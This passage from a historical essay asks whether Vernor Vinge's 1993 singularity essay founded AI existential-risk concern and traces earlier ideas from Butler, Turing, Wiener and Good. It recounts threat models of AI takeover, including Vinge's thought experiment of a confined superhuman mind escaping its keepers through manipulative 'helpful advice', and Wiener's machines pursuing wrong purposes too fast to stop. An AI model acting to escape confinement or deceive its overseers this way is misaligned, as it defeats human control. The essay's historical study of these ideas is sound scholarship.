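# Was Vernor Vinge's 1993 singularity essay the founding document of AI existential-risk concern?

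## The claim, and what Vinge's essay says

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Histories of this worry often give a large role to Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction writer and professor of mathematics at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Some writers trace concern about AI as an existential risk to him. Others trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, or to the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good in the decades after the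 Second World War.

### Who credits Vinge, and with what

The boldest version of the claim comes from Leike's doctoral thesis in computer science, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Leike called Vinge the first person to recognise that AI might be an existential risk, citing the first two sentences of the essay's abstract as evidence. He did not give Vinge priority for the *intelligence explosion*, Good's term for the runaway that follows when machines design still better machines. A few paragraphs before making the claim, he cited a 1965 paper by Good for that idea, ahead of Vinge.

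The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, places the "true origin" of the 2023 extinction warning in an essay that Vinge published in 1983, ten years before his 1993 essay. But the lines he quotes do not mention extinction. In them, Vinge predicts that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world will then pass far beyond human understanding. This is a claim about what people can foresee, and a reader could accept it without expecting AI to kill anyone.

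*History of AI Risk Thought* credits Vinge with starting the "modern era" of the subject by popularising the intelligence explosion. The contributor pedrochaves posted it on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It begins with Butler and credits Good with an explicit statement of the risk in 1970. It also seems to swap two dates, giving 1992 for the popularisation and 1993 for Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which came out in 1992.

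The blogger Noah Smith made a different sort of claim the day after Vinge died. In Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, he wrote that the essays of 1983 and 1993 contain "basically all of the concepts" that AI engineers, effective altruists and others still argue about. Smith praises the essays for their completeness rather than for being first. He says the mathematician John von Neumann imagined an intelligence explosion before Vinge, a credit Vinge himself did not give him.

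Most other accounts give Vinge a smaller role. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a historical chapter, says that the word "singularity" gained traction with the 1993 essay and that Vinge drew heavily on Good. The economist Quiggin (2026) describes him as a populariser in *The Singularity has been postponed*. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces a line from von Neumann to Good that Vinge and the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec extended. *Timeline of AI safety* names him as one of three commentators for the period from 1950 to 2000. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, omits Vinge from its historical passage, which goes from Butler through the playwright Karel Čapek, Turing, Wiener and Good to the present century.

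Locus' obituary, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), wrongly credits the 1993 paper with introducing the concept of the singularity. Vinge's own list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

### What "founding" can mean

These writers are partly talking about different things. A founding document might be the *first statement* of a worry, the earliest text to voice it, whether or not anyone was listening. Leike claims this of Vinge. It might also be the *first full argument*, the earliest text or body of work to make every claim that leads from smarter machines to a reason for acting. Or it might be the *source of the movement*, the text from which today's researchers and organisations took the worry, which is closer to what pedrochaves means. Vinge could be the source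 of the movement even if Butler made the first statement.

A full argument needs four claims:

1. Machines can surpass human intelligence.
2. Humans would then lose control.
3. This could end or permanently subject humanity.
4. It is near or likely enough to act on now.

A person can easily accept some of these claims without accepting the others. Someone may expect superhuman machines but also expect them to obey. Someone else may accept the first three claims but think the danger is so many centuries away that nobody alive needs to do anything about it.

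### Four routes and a date

Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version in its Winter 1993 issue.

Vinge starts from the proposition that technology is about to create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he sees four ways this could happen. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a single superhuman entity. People could become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human intellect directly. Only the first is an AI project in the usual sense, and the other three include humans in the superhuman intelligence.

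Vinge predicts that greater-than-human intelligence will arrive within thirty years. He bases this largely on the steady growth of computing power, citing Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

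The abstract does not include that second date. *Vernor Vinge*, an entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects AI predictions, marks the forecast as closed and incorrect because 2023 passed without superhuman intelligence. Under the range in the body of the essay, the forecast is still open in December 2026. People disagree about whether it will prove correct. Quiggin joked in October 2026 that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. Klainerman, writing after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids, still expects that, for the foreseeable future, improvements in AI that need new ideas will come from humans.

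Vinge was less certain than his abstract suggests. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the possibility of thinking machines, and Vinge allows that they may be right. He also reports on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge writes that if this second minority was right, the Singularity might never come, and the sign would be hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s.

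### The runaway

Vinge argues that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He supports this with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A being that ran such trials at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. Vinge expects an exponential runaway "beyond any hope of control", and he calls it the Singularity because existing models of the future become useless at that point.

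The word "singularity" was already in use before Vinge's essay. In a 1958 tribute, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge quotes the passage but distinguishes it from his own idea. He thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. The remark therefore doesn't support Smith's view that von Neumann was the first to have the idea of an intelligence explosion. Grba does report that von Neumann considered runaway AI in the mid-1940s and rejected it, but Vinge doesn't mention that.

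To explain the mechanism, Vinge quotes Good at length. Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. It would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge writes that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. He adds that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

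### Bans, confinement and rules

Vinge says that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He claims that work would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first. He asserts this more than he argues for it. The only ban he mentions comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he does not discuss whether states have succeeded in restraining other dangerous technologies.

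He spends longer on *confinement*, keeping a superhuman machine safe by restricting its contact with the world. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler also expected superhuman machines and considered them a threat, but he thought people could confine them with physical barriers or built-in rules and examine their results safely. Vinge replies with a thought experiment in which you are a prisoner in your own house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Ten years for you would be about five minutes for them. Over some years, he says, you would surely hit on "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free.

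Vinge's argument against confinement assumes that the machine's keepers would act on advice they could not fully check. This is a reasonable assumption, since nobody would build such a machine and then ignore its advice. The confined mind in his argument is only faster than its keepers, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would produce a single human insight. If confinement fails against a mind that is only faster, it has little chance against a strongly superhuman one.

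Vinge thinks built-in rules, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would fail for another reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous machine. His case against bans also relies on competition, so both arguments would be weaker if rival firms or states could bind one another.

### Extinction and what might be worse

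Vinge writes that things could get "pretty bad". He then calls extinction "one possibility" in a single sentence and adds, in an aside borrowed from Drexler, that governments with advanced nanotechnology might decide they no longer need citizens. He doesn't explain why or how superhuman machines would kill people. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* introduces the essay as a paper about the end of the world, which makes it sound more focused on that subject than it is.

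Vinge's phrase about the end of the human era also doesn't have to mean that humans die out. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, an extract of which Elon University has preserved, he explained that the closest analogy was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. Many animals survived that rise, but they no longer had much influence over what happened next.

He returns to the analogy with animals when he suggests that physical extinction may not be the scariest outcome. A post-human world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components of larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sided dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. They need not be flesh and blood, though they might be the closest thing left to what people now call human. If that situation lasted, it would be an existential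 catastrophe under the definition above, even if no one had set out to kill people. So Vinge does make the third claim, but only as a possibility and almost entirely by analogy.

### The path he hoped was safer

He does not conclude that anyone should stop. He writes that humans start the process and, like someone setting off an avalanche, have some freedom over how it begins, even if nobody can tell which nudge is the right one. He suggests pursuing *intelligence amplification*, his term for reaching superhuman intelligence by enhancing people with computers and networks. He considers this much easier than AI because humans already come with the hardest development problems solved.

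The projects he lists are mostly modest. He wants chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, office networks to make groups more effective than their individual members, and people to have network access wherever they are. He thinks the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, may reach the Singularity before anything else on the list. The strangest proposal is to give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures and see how the brains grow.

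This part of the essay fits poorly with its reputation as a warning. Vinge says he is not asking for AI research to lose attention or funding, and he recommends the amplification projects partly because they would bring the Singularity closer. He clearly believes the Singularity is near, but he calls for research on interfaces and networks and proposes none on how to control a superhuman machine.

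Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was a safer approach, but he admits that he could not. He is sure only that people should consider these proposals and that they may provide more options. An informal reviewer had warned him that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge adds that because humans evolved amid deadly competition, a creature made from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person.

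In the closing pages, Vinge considers the best case, in which humans become their own successors, treat unaltered people kindly and live as long as the universe allows. He finds even this unsettling. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, while a mind that grew enough might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Beings that could copy and merge pieces of themselves would have no fixed self. This future fits humanity's happiest dreams from one angle and looks much like his worst case from another. He declines to choose between the two views because he finds the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". It would be odd for a writer raising an alarm to end as Vinge does, with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown human comprehension.

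### Whom he cited

Vinge attached a list of thirty annotated sources. Nine are works of fiction, two of them his own. To support his claim that recognition of the cataclysm spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, he cites four items, none of which is a scientific or philosophical study of the danger: a story he published in 1966, his *Omni* piece, Greg Bear's "Blood Music", and *The End of Man?*, a tale that the physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote under a pen name.

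Vinge's list of sources has two entries for Good, one for the 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines and one for a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had said it, so he asked his readers for help. The list also includes Ulam, Drexler and Moravec.

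Vinge's essay does not cite Butler, Turing or Wiener. He may still have read them, and a symposium paper need not cover the history of its subject. But someone who learned of the subject only from this essay would have had no reason to look for worries about intelligent machines before the 1950s, when, in Vinge's telling, "there were very few who saw it".

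## Machines that displace us: Butler in 1863 and Turing in 1951

By the 1950s, people had been writing about machines taking over from humans for almost ninety years. Butler and Turing both described humans losing supremacy rather than going extinct. Machines would become the dominant power on Earth, and humans would live on beneath them, like the animals in Vinge's comparison.

### The letter from "Cellarius"

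On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" under the pen name Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate in his twenties who was farming sheep in the colony and had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The letter later appeared in his posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

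Others had come close to the idea before Butler. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about self-reproducing machines, quotes Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator finds machines making machines "even awful" to think about. In 1860 the botanist Asa Gray compared evolution to the gradual improvement of boats. Butler went further and asked where the improvement of machines would end.

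Butler starts with the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machinery, and compares it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. Because machines have developed far faster than animals or plants ever did, he proposes to regard them as a new kingdom of life. Machines survive by being useful to people, much as animals survive by natural selection, so humans are in effect their breeders. The watch, for instance, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.

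Butler then argues that machines will succeed humans as the ruling species, and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expects to do for machines what intellect has done for humans. Over the ages, humans would become the inferior race, weaker and less self-controlled than the machines.

Muehlhauser (2012), a timeline of ideas about the risks of machine intelligence, lists Butler's letter under "Machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity", but the middle of the letter is cheerful. Butler expects people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he thinks they will be "probably better off" tame than wild. He reasons that machines will look after people out of self-interest, because machines cannot eat people and need them to feed and repair machines, dispose of dead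 ones and, above all, produce new ones. If humanity vanished, he says, the machines would suffer at least as badly as the people of Britain would if all their animals died and foreign trade stopped.

This comfort lasts only as long as machines need people in order to reproduce. Butler thinks machines are a very long way from having reproductive organs of their own, but he notes that they already help to make other machines and that people would like nothing better than to speed the process up. Once machines could reproduce on their own, they would lose their motive for kindness. Butler does not say how they would treat humans then, and he never predicts that they would kill anyone.

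Butler then calls for "war to the death" against the machines. He says people should destroy every one of them and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection only proves that human servitude has already begun.

### How serious was Butler?

Several details suggest Butler was joking. He claims that being eaten has, on balance, made farm animals happier. He imagines the public's delight at "a fertile union between two steam engines". It's also odd that he demands the destruction of machines whose rule, he says, would leave people better off.

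Two years later, Butler contradicted himself in the same newspaper. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts"), he wrote that "a previous correspondent", meaning himself, was wrong to treat machines as separate creatures that would triumph over humanity. He now described them as extra limbs. An umbrella, for example, is an organ for wet weather, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, the division that matters is between rich people, who have many such limbs, and poor people, who have few.

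Butler returned to the darker view in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. Three of its chapters present "The Book of the Machines", a treatise by one of the country's scholars. The scholar writes that machines live like parasites on "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", and that the human body may waste away as they do more of its work. The scholar also argues that a machine can be lifelike even if it cannot reproduce unaided, using analogies such as the pollination of flowers by bees.

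Readers disagree about what Butler was mocking. The philosopher Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, says Butler was ridiculing opponents of the machine age. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the machine writings as a satire of Darwin's theory. Gonçalves's reading fits the 1863 letter poorly, because Butler had defended Darwin in *The Press* six months earlier, and in 1865 he wrote to Darwin that he had "always delighted" in the *Origin*.

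Butler's own account supports neither reading very well. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), in a passage Gonçalves quotes, he recalls wondering whether living things might be only very intricate mechanisms. If they were, machines might eventually become complicated enough to count as alive, and "we were certainly doing our best to make them so". He was exploring a puzzle about the nature of life, and he does not mention wanting to warn anybody.

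Butler need not have been sincere to be the first to state this worry, and he stated it clearly enough for later readers to take it seriously. In 1949 a Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to *The Times* about guarding against hostile machines "like Butler's Erewhonians", and Wiener later cited Butler too.

### Well-kept animals

The future in Butler's letter is less obviously an existential catastrophe. Humans would survive, eat well and "even improve". Someone who measures humanity's potential by how happy people are might say that nothing of value had been lost.

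But dogs have also improved under human care, in directions that their breeders chose. Butler's humans would have no say in what their descendants became, and they could not change their minds, since the machines would be "beyond our power to destroy". If humanity's potential includes the ability to choose its own future, this is a drastic and permanent loss of that potential, however kind the owners are. Butler's future therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it involves no deaths. The kindness might not last either, because it depends on the machines' continuing need for human labour.

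Human extinction entered the literature soon afterwards. In *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the novelist George Eliot has a narrator imagine humans growing feeble and dying out while unconscious machines take over the planet, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". By 1921 fiction had also depicted extermination, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". The play's robots began as obedient workers and, as IET's *Don't panic about Skynet-style superintelligence* recounts, "went on to kill off most of humanity".

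### Turing's learning machine

Turing had loved *Erewhon* since his late teens. His mother thought it had possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He mentioned the book at the end of "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk he gave in about 1951.

Turing's heresy was to deny that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, the chapter on the talk in *The Essential Turing* (2004), explains that Turing thought an intelligent machine would have to learn from experience. Its makers would start with a fairly simple machine and give it a suitable range of experiences, probably with a teacher choosing some of them. The machine would grow more elaborate and cope with a wider range of situations. He suggested that it could keep "indexes of experiences", ordered lists of the situations it had met, what it had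 done in each and whether the result was good or bad. It would describe each situation by its features, which would presumably help it recognise a similar one later.

A machine that learns like this has no obvious reason to stop at its teacher's level. Turing asks his audience to assume that such machines are possible and consider the consequences. Intellectuals would fear for their jobs. They would probably be wrong, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they could presumably go on learning without human teachers. Turing concludes that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control", in the way Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

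Turing makes a large leap from machines that think better than people to machines that are in charge. He does not say whether they would seize power or people would hand it to them, or what they would do with it. His machines improve by learning and conversation, but he does not suggest that they would design better machines, so he is not yet describing an intelligence explosion.

*Erewhon* is a strange book to cite for a takeover because, as Corneli (2015) points out in *Intelligent Machinery Revisited*, the machines in the novel never take control. The scholar's treatise alarms the Erewhonians so much that they destroy all machinery invented in the previous 271 years and forbid any more inventions. Turing's wording is accurate, since Butler's scholar does predict a takeover, but it leaves out that the Erewhonians believed the prediction and acted on it. The only opposition Turing foresees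 comes from religious intolerance and worried intellectuals, and he has little sympathy with either.

### "Remote but not astronomically remote"

Turing was more guarded in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He says a thinking machine might be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He adds that the pig or the rat might also supersede humanity, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. He thinks the danger from machines, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which makes it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause of anxiety.

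In this talk Turing left open whether people would lose control at all, and the harm he named was humiliation. He also expected the danger to come much later than the first machines that could pass for human. He thought that by the end of the twentieth century a computer could probably answer typed questions so well that people would struggle to tell it from a man. By January 1952 he had revised that forecast to at least a hundred years away.

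Newspapers had been far more lurid. Proudfoot quotes press reports from the mid-1940s in which people become "degenerate serfs" of the new electronic brains or "perish, victims of their own brain products". The public could read about extinction by computer several years before Turing's two talks.

### Who could have heard him

The BBC broadcast Turing's talk on the Third Programme, a highbrow national radio service, and repeated it on 3 July. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the typical audience for a Third Programme broadcast at around 90,000. He found one review, in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*. The reviewer disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused words, and he said expressly that it did not frighten him. Christopher Strachey, then a schoolteacher and later a leading theorist of programming, wrote Turing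 an excited four-page letter about how one might teach a machine. Both men responded to the claim that machines could think, and neither seems to have taken the talk as a warning.

The audience for the "Heretical Theory" is harder to establish. According to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service discussion programme made in Manchester. A panel debated each guest's presentation, and its regular members included the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Gonçalves also calls it a BBC broadcast.

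Other records leave it less clear whether the talk was broadcast. The catalogue entry for the typescripts at King's College, Cambridge, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), describes it only as "a lecture given to '51 Society' at Manchester". *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the website of Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, also calls it a lecture and keeps it separate from Turing's two broadcasts. Jones writes that after the May 1951 series Turing made only one more computer-related BBC broadcast, a panel discussion in January 1952. The talk is also missing from Jones's list of surviving broadcast texts in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016). Jones could have overlooked a programme from a regional studio, so these records do not rule out a broadcast.

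A journal printed the talk in 1996, but it may have appeared earlier, in the memoir that Turing's mother, Sara, published in 1959. Her chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012 centenary edition) describes the May 1951 talk as his "first broadcast" and then moves on to the 1952 panel. The second part of the memoir, on computing machinery and morphogenesis (the growth of biological form), might include the text, but the contents list does not show whether it does. If it does not, then for forty-five years the remark about machines taking control was available only to people who had heard the talk or seen a typescript. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, could have learned of the idea from him directly.

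### Was Turing joking?

Proudfoot thinks Turing's attitude to the fear of out-of-control machines was "gentle mockery", though she concedes that it had "a serious edge" and that he almost seemed to welcome the humbling of the human race. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing*, dismissed the endings of both talks as "comic-strip stuff".

Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* offers more specific evidence of mockery. It argues that by citing a satire like *Erewhon*, Turing signalled that his remark about the pig and the rat was ironic. But he cited *Erewhon* in the "Heretical Theory" talk and made the remark in a different one, on the BBC, so the citation is not evidence of how he meant it. The comparison with animals also supports his argument by showing that people already accept that another species could in principle overtake them,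 and ignore the possibility only because it is so distant.

Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks he meant what he said and looked forward to it. He finds the same argument in Turing's writings and public remarks every year from 1947 to 1951. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said the "masters" who planned a computer's work might resist losing their jobs to it and defend themselves with "well chosen gibberish". He called this reaction a very real danger. In 1948 he said the reluctance to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals was "purely emotional", and in 1950 he called a similar complaint the "heads in the sand" objection. Gonçalves concludes that Turing wanted machines to humble powerful intellectuals and spread power more evenly.

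Gonçalves is probably right that the forecast was sincere, since it is hard to believe that Turing repeated a mere joke for five years. His account of Turing's hopes is more speculative, because he pieces it together from asides. It also fits awkwardly with the broadcast, in which Turing says that people would feel humbled "as a species" and does not single out intellectuals. Neither scholar thinks Turing was trying to raise an alarm.

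### The four claims

Butler comes close to making all four claims in a single letter. He says that machines will surpass humans, though more in power and self-control than in intelligence, and that they will rule over humans, who will live like domestic animals. He expects this to take ages but demands action at once, because he thinks people may soon be unable to free themselves. If Cellarius were a real person who meant every word, his letter could fairly be called the first full argument. But Butler took the opposite side two years later, and then gave the argument to a character in a satire. He has a much stronger claim to being the first to state the worry, which he framed as subjection to machines.

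Turing makes the first claim more clearly than Butler and gives the learning machine as a reason for it. He makes the second in the "Heretical Theory" but leaves it open on the BBC. He does not make the third, because he never says machine control would be permanent or what would become of the people under it. As for the fourth, he thought the danger could reasonably cause anxiety, but he proposed no precautions and kept trying to work out how to build the machines.

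## Wrong purposes and runaway improvement: Wiener in 1960 and Good from 1959 to 1970

Turing never explained how machines that think better than people would end up in charge. Wiener and Good each offered a mechanism within about a year of each other. Wiener thought that even a machine less intelligent than its owners could do great harm by pursuing the wrong purpose too quickly for anyone to stop it. Good thought intelligent machines would design better ones until machines were far more intelligent than people.

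### Too fast to stop

Wiener was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) from a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959. He begins by attacking the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people inferred that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, and so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control of humanity. Wiener thinks they had more reason to worry than Butler did, because the machines of Butler's time "involved only power", whereas those of 1960 had begun to do some thinking and communicating.

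Wiener's argument does not need a machine that is more intelligent than people. He accepts that people may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but if it acts much faster than they can follow, they may not understand what it was doing until long after it has finished. Similarly, a driver who knows that the car is heading for a wall may still hit it before he can brake. An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their bodies.

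His main evidence is a checkers program developed at IBM. A simple checkers program gives a weight to each of several features of the board, such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely they can move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to search its record of past games for the weights that best separate wins from losses. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them, but remained clumsy in the endgame.

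Wiener says these programs escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This is a bit strong, since a programmer who loses to his program at checkers can still turn off the computer. But he can no longer predict what the program will do, which is enough for Wiener's argument.

### The purpose put into the machine

Speed would matter less if machines always did what people wanted. Wiener thinks it quite likely that learning machines will one day help decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real wars, because enough experience "would probably see humanity already wiped out". Programmers would instead have to use war games, whose rules define victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

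Wiener also gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, having made far more bottles than he can sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener then retells "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener concludes that people had better check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

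The danger Wiener describes requires a machine that both has the wrong purpose and acts too fast for people to correct it. His bottle factory is a good example of the wrong purpose but a rather poor example of speed, because the owner has six months to check his inventory. The war machine is a better example of both.

Wiener mentions Butler a second time when he compares machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, and concludes that the dominance Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines become more capable. This argument is separate from the one about bottles, and weaker, because Wiener does not explain why a machine would have wishes of its own, as a Greek philosopher did before he was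 enslaved.

He also does not expect machines to overtake people altogether any time soon. He says the brain is a much better control apparatus than a machine in the higher areas of logic. He thinks it will remain superior at some level for a long time at least, though that level may keep moving upwards.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his answer. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote. He argued that it has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

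Samuel's point about will does weaken Wiener's comparison with slaves, and Wiener had rather invited the objection. His tales about magic that takes people too literally include the genie of the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, but that story is about malice. In a 1949 warning that Vice quotes, Wiener had also used the image of a genie that would not willingly go back into its bottle.

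But the bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. "Subsidiary intentions" is a good name for the problem, since an owner who asks for maximum output has also asked, without noticing, for a warehouse full of bottles. Samuel's own program makes it hard to take comfort in the rule that nothing comes out which has not been put in. He put in a procedure for adjusting the weights, but he did not choose the weights it arrived at, and he could not foresee the moves that would beat him. The rule is true only if "put in" covers consequences the programmer never thought of.

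Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on one of Wiener's earlier papers, writing that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. That was a fair judgment about the computers of 1981, but Wiener was mostly worried about machines that nobody had built yet.

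Samuel calls Wiener's earlier paper, from 1952, level-headed. In it, Wiener said the danger from machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, not from any independent will. This is very close to the argument about the bottle factory. Samuel seems to have objected more to Wiener's later tone, and to the talk of machines dominating people, than to the idea that a machine might faithfully carry out a foolish instruction.

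### Good's explosion

Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park. As early as 1951, in his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, he suggested that a machine would probably overtake humans intellectually once it "could do its own programming". He did not yet say that each improvement would lead to further ones.

The mathematician von Neumann had come close to saying so in 1949. In lectures that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while machines above it could build ones more complex than themselves, and the process could become "explosive". These lectures are better evidence than the conversation Ulam remembered for Noah Smith's view that von Neumann had the idea first. But von Neumann was talking about complexity, and it was Good who applied the idea to intelligence.

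*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is an IBM research report based on a lecture of 17 December 1958, a year before Wiener spoke in Chicago. Most of it is about perceptrons, the simple artificial neural networks of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. On the last page, Good argues that once people have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design an even better one. He says an "explosion" will then clearly occur, and machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, so nobody will need to work. In his view, whether this leads to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" will depend on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

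Good thought people would probably build a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years. If they did, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. Counting from the lecture, that gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

He also worried that the change would be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a critical size, so the world might go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. As a modest but practical way to reduce the danger, he favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

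### The argument step by step

The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to Good's later and more polished version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes any one person at every intellectual task, and he derived the intelligence explosion from that definition in a few lines.

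Good assumes that people can and will build an ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answers that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gives no basis for that figure, though his argument depends heavily on it, because an intelligence explosion requires a machine that surpasses its designers rather than one that only matches them.

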